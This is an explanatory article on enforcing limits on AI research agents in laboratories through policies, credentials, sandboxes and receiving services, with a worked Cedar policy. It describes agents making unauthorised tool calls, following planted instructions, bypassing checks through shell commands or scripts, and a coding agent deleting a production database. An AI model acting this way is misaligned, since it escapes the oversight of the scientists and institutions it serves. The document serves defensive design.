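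The product page lists no actions that need a person's approval by default. It describes a background reviewer that flags wrong citations and numbers it cannot trace, but the reviewer does not check whether the agent had permission to act. Claude Science can submit jobs over SSH, a standard way of logging in to another computer and running commands there. If the account used for those jobs can reach the computer that controls a robot, the laboratory faces the same problem as with a general-purpose shell.

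Rosalind Workbench, OpenAI's equivalent for sequencing data, has a more visible checkpoint. OpenAI describes a workflow in which the user checks the inputs and approves the analysis plan, then follows the run. This approval applies to the computation and would not cover an experiment later based on the result.

The Model Hardware Standard deals with laboratory instruments. Anthropic developed it with the Janelia Research Campus and has opened an early version to selected laboratories and manufacturers. It gives each device a driver, software that translates between the computer and the machine, with simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". Users describe the device in ordinary language or let an agent interview them about it. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the agent can measure and adjust, and which safety limits the system will enforce.

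Such a limit depends on an accurate description. If a user enters the wrong maximum temperature, the agent receives the wrong maximum. Anthropic's examples concern the safe handling of equipment, and a robot arm can stay within its permitted speed while setting up an experiment that nobody approved. Anthropic describes no approval step that is on by default. Agents can also combine commands into a script that runs without the model reasoning at each step, so anyone who wants to approve the work has to do so before the script starts. Claude, Anthropic's model, created such a script when it learned to align a laser and saved the procedure as a single command.

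Anthropic acknowledges that the system still needs expert oversight. At the drug company Genentech, Claude treated errors as software bugs until researchers guided it to the actual cause, foam in the protein samples. The standard also works with other companies' models, and a laboratory using it with those models would not be bound by Anthropic's usage policy unless it accepted that policy for some other reason.

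Biomni, an open-source biomedical agent from Stanford University, leaves almost all limits to whoever installs it. Its developers warned users in 2025 that it ran model-written code with full system privileges, and advised them to isolate it.

### What a laboratory service adds

A laboratory that runs experiments for others can refuse any job that a customer's agent submits. The plate rules and list of permitted reagents in Ginkgo's protein experiment were specific to one collaboration, so other customers should not assume that the service includes them. Before connecting an agent, a customer should ask whether a person reviews each order, whether the agent's account can spend money or add materials, and what happens to a job that the software rejects. If the agent can resubmit a rejected job without limit, it can keep changing the job until it passes.

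### Who would notice a breach

The table classifies the main limits by how they work. The last column is a judgement about who is best placed to notice a breach.

| Limit | Kind | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Professional involvement and human review in medicine (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Contract term | The deployer; the developer sees the text but rarely what happens to the patient |
| Telling patients that AI was involved (Anthropic) | Contract term | The deployer; a patient who was never told has no reason to complain |
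| Independent safety limits on hazardous equipment (Anthropic) | Contract term that obliges the customer to install a block | Staff at the equipment |
| Review before GPT-Rosalind-6 results inform experiments (Infobae) | Contract term | The customer |
| GPT-Rosalind for approved users only (OpenAI) | Account restriction, backed by contract | The customer's administrator, and OpenAI through monitoring |
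| No help with biological weapons from GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (OpenAI) | Trained refusal | OpenAI, after the event |
| Fable 5.1 hands over biology research queries (Anthropic) | Software block | Anthropic, if its safeguards recognise the query |
| Switching on Claude Science and its connectors (Anthropic) | Account restriction on most plans for organisations | The customer's administrator |
| Device limits in the Model Hardware Standard (Anthropic) | Software block based on the user's description | The instrument's operator |
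| No clinical use of AlphaFold Server or AlphaGenome | Contract term | Probably only the user's own institution |
| Plate rules in the Ginkgo experiment | Software block | Ginkgo's and OpenAI's staff |

Most of the medical limits are contract terms, and the person who agreed to them is usually best placed to notice a breach. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that the developer may lack the context to judge risk. It may see a command to heat a block to 95 degrees without knowing whether the block holds water or something flammable, or a report about a variant without knowing whether the reader is a statistician or the patient's doctor. If it tried to make those judgements itself, it would have to block a lot of harmless work. Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do through connected systems, and asks anyone who connects a model to hardware to work out what could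 go wrong.

Critics say developers use these limits to shift liability away from themselves. Bloomberg Government describes OpenAI's disclaimer about legal advice as one way developers protect themselves from claims. The law firm Baker Donelson noted that after OpenAI's October 2025 policy change, its tools would keep answering medical and legal questions as before, and that the revision essentially tried to limit the company's liability. Neither was writing about laboratory agents, but the objection applies more strongly to them, because a review requirement prevents nothing if a tool call succeeds without review.

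The critics have the stronger argument on enforcement, partly because the vetted-access programmes show that a developer can ask about a customer's setting, check who the customer is and watch for work outside the approved purpose, as OpenAI says it does for GPT-Rosalind. Developers built these programmes mainly out of fear of weapons, and a misused research result in a cardiology clinic is unlikely to get the same attention. Even so, a developer cannot see a laboratory's freezer or its ethics approvals, so the deployer would still have to supply the missing limits.

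Some monitoring is also moving to customers. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic is introducing in stages, companies keep their data in cloud storage they control, and by default their own staff do any human review of suspected misuse. This protects confidential research, but companies that adopt it need someone to do the reviews.

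## Writing the limits as rules that software can check

Model developers leave most limits on an agent's actions to the customer, so laboratories have to write their own. Many start with the phrase "for research use only". A person can make some sense of it, but software cannot check a tool call against it because it doesn't specify an agent, an action, the data or equipment involved, or any condition. For example, if an agent asks to email a table of genetic variants to a cardiologist, the phrase doesn't determine whether the harness should send it.

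### Instructions that depend on the model

Some teams put the phrase in the agent's written instructions. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent systems in production use and 26 security add-ons. They point out that limits written in ordinary language work only if the model complies, and that hidden text in a document can mislead the same model. They consider this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". That is a little harsh, since an instruction makes accidental violations less likely, but it gives no protection once the model has misread the situation.

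The instruction may also never reach the agent. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a public library of 163 skills, which are written procedures for research agents. Each skill has an instruction file that the agent reads when a task calls for it. They searched every file for wording that might limit its scope, checked the matches by hand, and counted a file only if they could point to an exact clause. They found explicit limits in 10 of the 163 files, including five of the nine clinical, regulatory and translational skills and two of the six for imaging, neuroscience and pathology.

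The library's README, an introduction for human readers, describes the imaging and pathology work as research-only and excludes patient-specific diagnosis and treatment from the healthcare AI skills. But the agent loads the instruction file, not the README, and someone who installs a single skill by name may never see the README.

Ten is a lower bound because the search could have missed unusual wording. All five authors work or used to work for K-Dense, which maintains the library, so this is not an independent audit, although anyone can check the public files. Many of the 163 skills cover tasks such as plotting, where a clinical limit would be odd, so the four clinical skills without a confirmed limit are more worrying than the overall total.

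One of the better files, for clinical reports, labels its output as a draft that is not for clinical use. It requires a verified list of source facts before the agent writes, and it instructs the agent to stop if qualified review is missing. These instructions name an action and some conditions, but the model still judges whether the conditions are met. The skills can also include a field for expected tools, and 94 of them list a shell there. Kassis and colleagues call this field advisory because only some agent programs act on it.

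### From a phrase to a rule

The university group studying inherited heart muscle disease can turn "for research use only" into rules by taking its agent's ten tools one at a time. For the report tool, the group starts with the actor. This should be the agent under its own account, because software cannot tell an agent that uses a scientist's login from the scientist. The action is saving a report, and the resource is the project folder. The condition is that the report contains only group results, which is still too vague to check, so the group has to choose a number. The rule then reads:

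*The heart agent may save a report in the project folder if every result in it covers at least ten participants.*

Software can apply this rule if something counts the participants. Variants that cause inherited heart disease are rare, and many will have fewer than ten carriers among the 2,000 volunteers, so the rule holds back some of the findings the group most wants. A lower limit would release those findings but make individual volunteers easier to recognise. The group could keep the limit of ten and have the lead investigator look up the rare variants without the agent.

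The rule also needs a budget, an expiry date and a named person who may amend it. Without a budget, an agent can repeat a permitted action any number of times. For a series of experiments, campaign limits serve this purpose. A permission with no expiry date can remain in force after the project has ended and the people who understood why they gave it have left. If no one is named, whoever finds the rules inconvenient will probably amend them.

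### How permissions and prohibitions combine

A policy check is ordinary software, separate from the model, that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. It should allow a call only if all of these are true:

- at least one rule permits the action;
- no rule forbids it;
- its parameters, such as quantities and recipients, are within range;
- any approval it needs is current.

The first requirement produces default deny, meaning the check refuses anything that nobody has expressly permitted. If a colleague connects an eleventh tool to the heart agent, the agent cannot use it until someone writes a rule allowing it. The alternative, a list of forbidden actions, works only if its writers think of everything. Wang and colleagues trace every public incident in their collection to systems that allowed everything by default, including one in July 2025 in which a coding agent from the company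 Replit deleted a production database. They do not compare how often these systems and default-deny systems fail, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The stronger argument for default deny is that when someone forgets a rule, the agent is blocked and a scientist complains, rather than the agent causing an accident.

A prohibition must override a permission because several people write rules, often months apart. Suppose the lead investigator forbids the agent to send out results about individuals, and a postdoc later permits it to share the whole project folder with a partner hospital. Both rules apply to a report about participant 417 in that folder. If the newer rule took precedence, the postdoc would have cancelled the prohibition, perhaps without knowing about it. When prohibitions override permissions, no new permission can cancel one, and a reviewer can learn what the agent must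 never do by reading the prohibitions alone. But anyone who needs an exception has to edit the prohibition itself.

Cedar is a language for writing such rules, and Open Policy Agent is a common alternative. Before each operation, the application checks with Cedar's engine that the request is authorised. Each request names the actor (which Cedar calls the principal), an action, a resource and a context, which holds any other facts the rules need. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies the language to AI agents, whose tool parameters are available to the rules through the context.

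Cedar has only two kinds of rule, `permit` and `forbid`. If P1, P2 and so on stand for the permissions that match a request, and F1, F2 and so on for the prohibitions that match it, then:

allowed = (P1 or P2 or …) and not (F1 or F2 or …)

The order of the rules does not affect the decision. AWS reports that it has used automated reasoning to prove this, and to prove that the engine denies any request no rule permits and that prohibitions override permissions. The proof covers only the engine, so if a laboratory writes a bad rule, the engine will apply it as written.

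In this scheme, ranges and approvals become conditions inside the rules. A limit that should always hold belongs in a prohibition, because permissions are joined by "or" and a limit inside one permission does not restrict the others. For example, if the ten-person minimum appeared only in the permission for reports, the agent could send the same results by email.

### A policy for the ten-tool agent

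The following Cedar policy covers all ten tools. The "project" area contains the report folder, the draft-protocol folder and the members' mailing list. Dates are numbers, so 20270331 is 31 March 2027.

```
// Search public databases, at most 5 variants per query
permit (
  principal == Agent::"heart",
  action == Action::"search",
  resource in Source::"public"
) when { context.variantCount <= 5 };

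// Read the coded cohort while the hospital's approval is current
permit (
  principal == Agent::"heart",
  action == Action::"read_cohort",
  resource == Dataset::"coded_cohort"
) when { context.today <= resource.approvedUntil };

// Run code on the isolated machine, up to 500 hours in total
permit (
  principal == Agent::"heart",
  action == Action::"run_code",
  resource == Machine::"isolated"
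) when { context.hoursUsed + context.hoursRequested <= 500 };

// Save reports and draft protocols, and email project members
permit (
  principal == Agent::"heart",
  action in [Action::"save_report", Action::"save_protocol",
             Action::"send_email"],
  resource in Area::"project"
);

// No reports or emails with results on fewer than 10 people
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"heart",
  action in [Action::"save_report", Action::"send_email"],
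  resource
) unless { context has smallestGroup && context.smallestGroup >= 10 };

// No robot runs, orders, patient records or changes to these rules
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"heart",
  action in [Action::"submit_run", Action::"order_dna",
             Action::"read_record", Action::"write_record",
             Action::"amend_rules"],
  resource
);

// Nothing at all after 31 March 2027
forbid (principal == Agent::"heart", action, resource)
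unless { context has today && context.today <= 20270331 };

// Only the lead investigator may amend the rules
permit (
  principal == User::"lead_investigator",
  action == Action::"amend_rules",
  resource == Rules::"heart"
);
```

The harness has to fill in the context with software that the agent cannot alter. If the agent reported its own smallest group, the rule would again depend on the model's honesty. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so other software must keep the running total of computing hours. The expiry rule applies only to the agent, because a rule that applied to everyone would stop the lead investigator from renewing the policy.

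Suppose the agent makes three requests in January 2027, while the hospital's approval is still valid.

The agent first asks to save a report comparing 40 carriers of a variant with the other 1,960 volunteers. The permission for the project area matches the request. No prohibition matches, because the smallest group has 40 people, the date is within range and saving a report is not on the list of banned actions. Cedar therefore allows the request.

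The agent's next request is to submit a liquid-handler run. No permission covers this, so default deny alone would refuse it, but a prohibition also matches. The prohibition would still block the run if somebody later wrote a permission for the robot. Cedar also returns the prohibition's name with its refusal, so the group can see why the request failed.

The agent then asks to search ClinVar for 212 variants from one participant. The group permits searches of approved databases, including ClinVar, but limits each query to five variants. No permission matches, so Cedar refuses the request. It returns an empty list of deciding rules, as it would for a tool not mentioned in the policy. A group that wants the reason for such refusals in its logs could write the limit as a prohibition.

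The agent could still send those 212 variants in 43 smaller searches. A daily maximum would slow it down, but legitimate work on 2,000 volunteers also takes many searches, so the laboratory couldn't distinguish the two by counting. Searching a downloaded copy of the database would be safer, since the queries would never leave the laboratory.

The policy must also handle missing information. Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. This is safe for a permission, because the request then lacks that permission, but if Cedar ignores a prohibition, the request may go through. Suppose the software that counts participants crashed and supplied no number. A prohibition that only compared the number with ten would produce an error, so Cedar would ignore it and allow the report. Adding `context has smallestGroup` prevents this by first testing whether the number exists. Cedar can also check rules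 against a schema, which describes the fields that requests should contain, and the harness can refuse any request for which Cedar reports an error.

### Checking the policy for gaps

Wang and colleagues use six dimensions to compare how systems set an agent's scope, and these also work as a checklist. The dimensions come mostly from coding agents, but they apply to a laboratory too.

| Dimension | Question | Answer in the heart agent's policy |
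|---|---|---|
| Boundary object | Which tools, files, networks, machines, data stores and credentials does the limit cover? | Tools, data, folders and one machine, but no networks or credentials |
| Boundary definition | Do people set it with a command, a settings file, a menu, a preset mode, an account permission or ordinary language? | A policy file |
| Granularity | Does it apply to the whole system, or to each resource, tool or parameter? | To parameters for searches, code and group results; otherwise to whole tools |
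| Enforcement level | Does the application, the agent framework, the operating system, a virtual machine or the cloud service apply it? | Not stated |
| Default stance | What may the agent do before anyone sets a limit? | Nothing |
| Mutability | Can the limit widen or narrow while the agent works? | The agent can do neither; the lead investigator can do both |

The checklist reveals two gaps in the policy. The policy calls a machine "isolated" but doesn't specify that it has no network connection or stored passwords, so somebody could connect it to the internet without breaking a rule. It also doesn't specify which layer of the system enforces the rules. An agent with a shell might get around a check in the application, but it would need a flaw in the operating system to get around a check enforced by the operating system.

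Mutability is easy to neglect. Wang and colleagues found that most production systems that let users change limits during a session let them loosen the limits but not tighten them. Each time a user clicks "always allow", the agent gains a permission that nobody is likely to remove, and few systems display the accumulated permissions. The heart agent's expiry date is a crude remedy that forces the group to reconsider all the limits at least once.

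A policy can pass this check and still be incomplete, because the six dimensions do not cover the actor, the budget or the expiry date. They cover how a limit can change, but not who may change it. Wang and colleagues use a separate heading, policy specification, to record who writes the rules.

### How Brain Researcher divides authority

Written rules can govern parts of a research project besides tool calls. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a brain-scan analysis platform that divides authority among the researcher, the language model and ordinary software. The researcher frames the question, decides which analyses are acceptable, approves the plan, interprets the results and words the final claims. The model turns the request into a search, compares the datasets and methods that the software returns, and explains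 the output. The software determines whether a tool exists, whether the data are ready, whether the policy permits the run and whether the run produced the expected files.

The model therefore cannot invent a tool's identifier, override a refusal caused by missing data, declare a run successful without its output files, or accept a scientific claim that has not been reviewed. A language model could write something plausible but wrong about any of these. The heart agent's participant count is likewise a deciding fact that comes from a source other than the model.

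Brain Researcher also converts general rules into checks on particular fields. One rule for predictive models requires a fold manifest, a file that assigns participants to rounds of training and testing, so that nobody tests a model on the same people it was trained on. To enforce this rule, the software checks one field in the dataset's record and prevents the analysis from starting if that field is empty.

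Chen and colleagues call this a hard constraint. Soft constraints cover choices on which experts disagree, such as whether to subtract the brain-wide average signal from a scan. For these, the software issues a warning, and the researcher has to run the analysis both ways or add a caveat. A laboratory could use soft constraints for questions of method, but they are unsuitable for limits on authority because an agent can carry on after a warning.

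A rule that requires an approved plan should specify who must approve it, because otherwise a plan that no person has read could satisfy the rule. In the platform's interactive mode, a person must approve, change or reject each plan before it runs. In its more autonomous mode, a critic or supervisor component decides under a policy written in advance, and some benchmark runs skip human approval.

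One of the platform's case studies shows how a formal review can fail. A collaborator expected schizophrenia to alter connections between brain networks more than connections within them. After a server fault, the system fell back on a general-purpose coding agent, which counted any statistically significant difference as support, even if it was in the wrong direction, so the hypothesis appeared to hold in almost every version of the analysis. Automated review missed the mistake, and a person found it by inspecting the code and results. After correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis.

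The team then added a check on direction and a warning whenever the system falls back on a general agent. In a later test, the review accepted none of 16 invalid analyses. With so few cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 19 percent, and the team had assembled the cases after adding the new check. The case suggests that formal rules mostly catch mistakes somebody has already thought of. It is also a reason to write down what the system does when a component fails, which for a limit on authority should be to stop.

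### What resists formal rules

The limit on patient-specific advice is easy to understand but can't be fully written down. Software can check a report for names and participant codes, count the people behind each row of a table and restrict the recipients, but these checks don't settle whether a passage is advice about a patient. For example, the sentence "Carriers of this variant who faint during exercise should see a specialist within days" names nobody and describes a group. It would be ordinary background in a review article, but if the cardiologist who reads the report has one such patient, it is advice about that patient.

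The heart agent's policy has this weakness because its participant count covers only tables, so a sentence about participant 417 in the accompanying text would pass. Wang and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an example from programming. Whether it is safe to delete all temporary files in a project depends on what the project uses them for, and a list of forbidden commands does not include that information.

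The group could instead use a stricter rule, such as letting the agent save tables but no free text. Software can check that rule completely, but the rule also blocks harmless explanations that would help readers understand the tables. Another option is to hold all free text until a scientist has read it. This leaves the judgement to the scientist, who should be making it, but it takes up their time, and they will eventually read less carefully.

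A second language model could read the text instead. Wang and colleagues warn that whatever misleads the first model may also mislead its judge, and that such judges are much less accurate on material unlike their training examples. The group can reduce this risk by using the judge's verdict only in a prohibition, so that it can stop a report or send it to a scientist but cannot authorise anything the other rules forbid. The judge's mistakes will then either delay harmless reports or miss harmful ones that would have passed without it.

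Language models can also help write the rules, but people need to check the result. In AgentSpec, a system that Wang and colleagues cite, a model generated only about 71 percent of the necessary constraints. Default deny makes such omissions less dangerous because a missing prohibition matters only where a permission is too broad. The biologist who knows why a limit exists often cannot read policy code, and the programmer who writes the code may not know that a few rare variants can identify a person. It therefore helps to keep a plain sentence beside each rule, as in the policy above, and to have both people work through example requests before the agent makes any.

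## Enforcing the limits through tools, credentials and networks

A policy file works only if software enforces it at a point that the agent's requests have to pass through. The heart group's policy forbids liquid-handler runs, but if the agent can log in to the robot's control computer from a shell, it can start a run without passing the policy check. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents in shared data systems, uses the term "execution boundary" for the line between a model's decision to act and the act itself, and argues that enforcement is possible only there.

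A group can set a limit in seven places: the prompt, the model's training, the list of tools, the policy check, the agent's credentials, the sandbox and network around it, and the service that receives the request. The prompt and training influence what the model tries to do, and the other five determine what happens when it tries.

### Why instructions alone do not enforce

Putting a limit in the prompt is easy. In GEN, a biotechnology magazine, the researcher Le Cong recommends adding this sentence to an agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is a default-deny rule. It is worth including because an agent that has been told its limits wastes less time on requests that other software will refuse. But the rule only works if the model notices that an action is missing from the protocol and then stops.

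*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), as summarised in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested models on 200 tasks designed to tempt them into calling tools outside their role. With the prompt as the only control, models made unauthorised calls at rates of 48.5 to 68.5 percent. Listing the permitted tools one by one in the prompt reduced this to between 4 and 37 percent. The rate was zero with a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that hid the forbidden tools from the model and blocked any call to them.

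The proxy's zero violations are unsurprising, since a program that blocks every forbidden call can record a violation only if it has a bug. The figures for prompts are more informative, though they probably overstate the problem today. *Prompts Don't Protect* tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3.5, small models that much better ones have since replaced, and its tests were designed to provoke violations, unlike ordinary laboratory work. Still, the failure rates varied so widely that a group can't infer its own model's rate from another group's, and would have to measure it again after every update. The proxy added less than 2 milliseconds per request, so speed is no reason to rely on the prompt instead.

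Other text the agent reads can also override its prompt, including instructions that somebody has planted in a web page or a supplier's protocol. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites tests in which an agent based on GPT-4 followed planted instructions about 24 percent of the time, and nearly twice as often when the attacker reinforced the planted text. Developers have since trained models to give some instructions priority over others, which has helped but not solved the problem.

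Training has a different weakness. A trained refusal applies in every laboratory that uses the model, but the developer can't train in a rule that only one group has. Mixing buffer on a liquid handler is usually harmless, so there is no reason to train a model to refuse it just because one group wants a scientist to start each run. Broader refusals would not enforce that group's rule, and they would block more legitimate biology.

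### Taking tools away

An agent cannot call a tool that its harness does not offer. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) applies this to drug discovery. A supervising agent plans the work and hands each step to a worker with a particular role. Ordinary code then removes every tool that the role does not permit. A worker that searches the literature, for example, cannot start docking, a computationally demanding simulation of how a molecule fits into a protein.

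Mozi applies these restrictions in its strict mode, which is meant for production. Its permissive mode, meant for debugging, gives every worker the full set of tools. If a developer forgets to switch permissive mode off, the restrictions no longer apply, and the system will probably seem to work as well as before. A laboratory that adopts such a design should prevent the harness from starting real work in permissive mode.

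Cao and colleagues compared Mozi with Biomni, the open-source agent that leaves most limits to its user, on 88 drug-discovery tasks. With the larger of two language models, Mozi got 33 of 54 classification tasks right to Biomni's 20, and 6 of 26 multiple-choice questions to Biomni's 4. With the smaller model, Mozi led by only 25 to 23 and 2 to 1. Role-based limits evidently didn't severely impair Mozi, but the two agents differ in many other ways, so the better scores can't be attributed to the limits. The benchmark also measures only correct answers and doesn't test whether a worker could access a forbidden tool. Cao and colleagues list stronger sandboxing and machine-checkable tool rules as future work.

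A list of permitted tools is often too coarse because it doesn't limit how each tool is used. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a tool that sends money, where the model may still fill in any recipient. The heart agent's email tool has the same problem, which is why the policy names the project's mailing list as well as the tool. In ToolFence, before the work begins, a separate model call receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside documents, and sets bounds for each sensitive parameter. Ordinary software then replaces the model's account of what each tool does with one that people have reviewed, so the model that sets the bounds cannot widen its own authority. The review matters because tool descriptions may come from third parties, who could describe a tool that places orders as a search tool.

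### Tools that hold a fixed procedure

A stricter approach is to stop the agent from writing code at all. Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026) propose a method called typed mediation in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*. They designed it to address a scientific problem. A model asked to repeat an analysis of the same data may fit a different curve or report a different peak, and there is no obvious way to decide which answer to trust. In typed mediation, each tool contains one researcher's exact procedure for one instrument, obtained through structured interviews. The model chooses and combines the tools, but the calculations inside them are fixed.

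*ChatSpatial* does something similar for spatial transcriptomics, methods that map gene activity across a slice of tissue. The model selects from tool descriptions that have already passed validation. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) goes further and does not let the model build the workflow. The model only turns the researcher's question into a structured statement of intent, and ordinary code produces the steps from that.

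These designs are mainly meant for reproducibility, but they also reduce the agent's authority, because an agent that can't write code can't write the code that contacts a robot. It also can't improvise. A researcher who wants an analysis that isn't already packaged must wait for someone to package it, and interviewing a scientist about every instrument takes time. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a group that does the same few analyses every week, but it is a bad one for exploratory work, where an agent is useful mostly for trying things that no one has set up.

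In *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) try to keep more of that freedom through schema gating. The researcher and the model can discuss anything, but nothing runs until the complete workflow passes a check against a schema, which specifies what each field may contain. If a field is missing or has the wrong type, the system asks the researcher for it.

They distinguish this from describing tools with schemas, which is already common. If an agent can also run an unchecked script, the schema describes the tools but does not limit what the agent can do. They also want the check to cover the whole workflow instead of one call at a time. Suppose the first step loads a dataset and the second trains a model on a column the dataset does not have. Each call is valid on its own, but a check of the whole plan would find the mismatch before any computation starts.

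The case for this design rests on interviews and a review. Strickland and colleagues interviewed 18 experts at ten industrial organisations, in fields such as food science and speciality chemicals, who wanted both repeatable runs and free conversation. They then used language models, in 15 separate sessions, to rate 20 existing systems from 1 to 5 on each quality. Only OpenAI's tool calling in strict mode and Microsoft's Copilot Studio scored at least 3.5 on both. The sessions agreed closely, which shows that the ratings were consistent but not that they were accurate. Eight of the ten authors work for Intellegens, and the interviewees came from the company's professional network. Nobody has yet tested the proposed architecture, and Strickland and colleagues call such a test their most pressing next step.

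A schema gate that works as intended checks whether an action is complete and consistent, so it would pass a liquid-handler run with sensible volumes and a valid plate layout. The gate enforces a research-only restriction only if the group leaves robot workflows out of the register of permitted workflows or adds a policy check after the gate.

### What a policy check does to the work

Many tools will carry out any well-formed call, even one that the rules forbid. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls the result a silent wrong state. For example, an agent cancels a booking it had no right to cancel and reports success, and no one notices that the database is now wrong. The paper proposes a set of short Python conditions that read the call's parameters and the current database before each action, and block the call if it breaks a rule. Earlier systems such as AgentSpec already used checks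 of this kind, as the paper acknowledges.

The new finding in *Reason Less, Verify More* is that the checks raised the share of tasks the agents completed as well as making them safer, although people usually expect limits to make an agent less useful. The benchmark graded the final state of the database, and a wrongful change could make the task impossible to finish correctly, so blocking the change left the agent a chance to find a permitted way. An agent that overwrites the only copy of a raw data file could likewise make its task impossible to finish correctly. Blocking an action helps the agent complete a task only if there is a permitted way to do it. If a user asks the heart agent for a robot run and no alternative is acceptable, a block ends the task.

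*Agentao* (2026), a general harness for agents, can allow a request, refuse it, or pause for a person to decide. It applies fixed safety prohibitions before the user's own rules. It also has a sandbox for shell commands and files, because a policy check covers only the request. "Run analysis.py" is the same request whether the file calculates an average or contacts a robot.

The check is harder to evade if it runs in a separate program. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) places this program between the agent and the data source, where it examines both the request and the reply. In the heart group's case, if the hospital had removed the volunteers' names but overlooked a column of doctors' notes, the program could remove that column before the model read it.

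### Giving the agent its own identity

These programs can limit the agent only if they can distinguish it from the people it works for. An agent that borrows a scientist's login can do whatever the scientist can do, and its actions appear in the logs as the scientist's. If the cardiologist in the heart group lent the agent a hospital login, the agent could write to patient records from any program that accepted the login, regardless of the agent's tool list.

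A delegated credential avoids this. The agent has its own account, and a scientist authorises it to act on his or her behalf. An identity service then issues a token, a signed piece of data that names both the scientist and the agent, lists the operations it covers and expires after a short time, perhaps an hour. The system that receives a request verifies the signature and reads these fields. It should allow an operation only if that operation is in all three of these sets:

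allowed = (what the scientist may do) ∩ (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the token covers)

The symbol ∩ means that only operations in every set are allowed. So a scientist who is allowed to start robot runs cannot pass that right to an agent that does not have it.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* adds a policy written by the owner of the data. This policy sets the maximum access, and a second policy can narrow it for one registered agent but never widen it. In the heart study, the hospital would write the first policy and the university group the second. If a postdoc loosened the group's rules by mistake, the agent still couldn't get anything the hospital had withheld. The design assumes that the agent can't choose its own policy, pose as another agent or bypass the check, so the laboratory still has to prevent all three.

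Tokens can still be too broad. Under the Model Context Protocol, which many laboratories use to connect agents to tools, a client's login to a server covers every call the server will accept in that session. *Tool-Use Binding* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a proposal, not a standard), would tie each authorisation to a single call with exact parameters and make it expire after use. An agent with approval to run a search could not then use that approval to send a message.

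If the key to the scheduler is in a file that the agent's code can read, the agent can use it without passing the policy check. The harness should therefore keep the key where the agent cannot access it, and attach it to a request only after the check has allowed the call. This requires somebody to create accounts, renew them and withdraw them when a project ends, and it may be impossible on older instruments that have one password for everybody.

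### Closing the network

A sandbox is a computing environment in which a program can use only the files and network addresses that its operator has opened. It is the best limit for code because nobody has to predict what the code will do. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of the 21 production systems they reviewed let users set boundaries of this general kind, while none used a second model to judge whether each action matched the user's intention. Defaults vary widely. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in a container without network access, while its rival Aider has no sandbox.

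Chen and colleagues limit Brain Researcher, the brain-scan platform, to certain folders, control network access and dangerous tools with separate switches, set time limits, and require an approval phrase before a pipeline starts. The platform also has an administrative route for running tools directly, which was off in the version they evaluated.

Cutting off the network is simple, but many biological analyses need software packages and reference genomes from the internet. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the analyses in 20 published studies. All web traffic went through a gateway, a separate program with a list of permitted sites, mostly sources of software packages. For anything else, the agent had to submit a web address and a reason, and a language model decided whether to allow it. The model approved requests for documentation and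 reference data but refused requests for the original papers and their processed results, which would have given away the answers.

The agents could still do long tasks under this arrangement. Across 13 models, attempts averaged 6.8 hours and about 700 turns, and the best model reproduced 48 percent of the requested results. That score is weak evidence about the gateway, because Koch and colleagues did not compare the gateway with open access. They built it to prevent cheating on a test, and they do not report the judge's error rate.

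A laboratory would have to change two things before copying this design. First, after approving a request, the BixBench3 system either downloaded the file for the agent or added the whole host to the permitted list. A laboratory should use only the download option, which is much safer because a host that offers a reference genome may also accept uploads. Second, the judge model could widen the agent's access based on a reason the agent wrote. Fixed rules should first exclude instruments, suppliers and patient systems, so that a persuasive reason can never give the agent access to them. The model can then handle the remaining requests, where a mistake would do less harm.

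### The service that receives the request

The last place to enforce a limit is the scheduler, supplier or database that would carry out the request. It receives the actual job, whichever program sent it, so a check there can catch requests that bypassed all the earlier limits. The check usually can't determine why the agent made the request, and it doesn't stop results from going to the wrong reader. Somebody else often owns the software and may not want to change it for one customer.

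A service can refuse an account that lacks permission much more easily than it can recognise AI agents in general. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published in July, found that barriers built into biological design tools did not reliably exclude today's AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, says that restrictions on individual tools may become less effective as agents learn to coordinate several of them. A laboratory should keep its own limits in place and treat any barrier in an outside tool as extra protection.

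### One robot run, seven limits

Suppose the heart agent decides that a candidate variant needs a quick test and tries to start a liquid-handler run. It could call the "submit run" tool, send the scheduler a command from a shell, or save a script in a folder that the scheduler checks. The table shows whether each of the seven limits would stop the run on its own.

| Limit | "Submit run" tool | Shell command to the scheduler | Script in the scheduler's folder | Main cost |
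|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Probably | Probably | Less reliably, since saving a file does not look like starting a run | Almost none |
| Model's training | No, the run looks harmless | No | No | Refusals of some legitimate biology |
| Tool list | Yes, if it leaves the tool out | No, if it includes a shell | No, if it includes saving files | The agent can't improvise |
| Policy check | Yes | No, it sees only a permitted request to run code | Only if the folder is outside the permitted area | Someone must write and maintain rules |
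| Credentials | Yes, if the tool uses the agent's own account | Yes, unless another key is within reach | Only if the account cannot write to the folder | Accounts to create, renew and withdraw |
| Sandbox and network | No, the harness makes the call from outside | Yes, if there is no route to the scheduler | Yes, if the sandbox has no access to the folder | Blocked downloads and a list to maintain |
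| Receiving service | Yes, if it requires a scientist's sign-off | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | A scientist's time, and changes to the scheduler |

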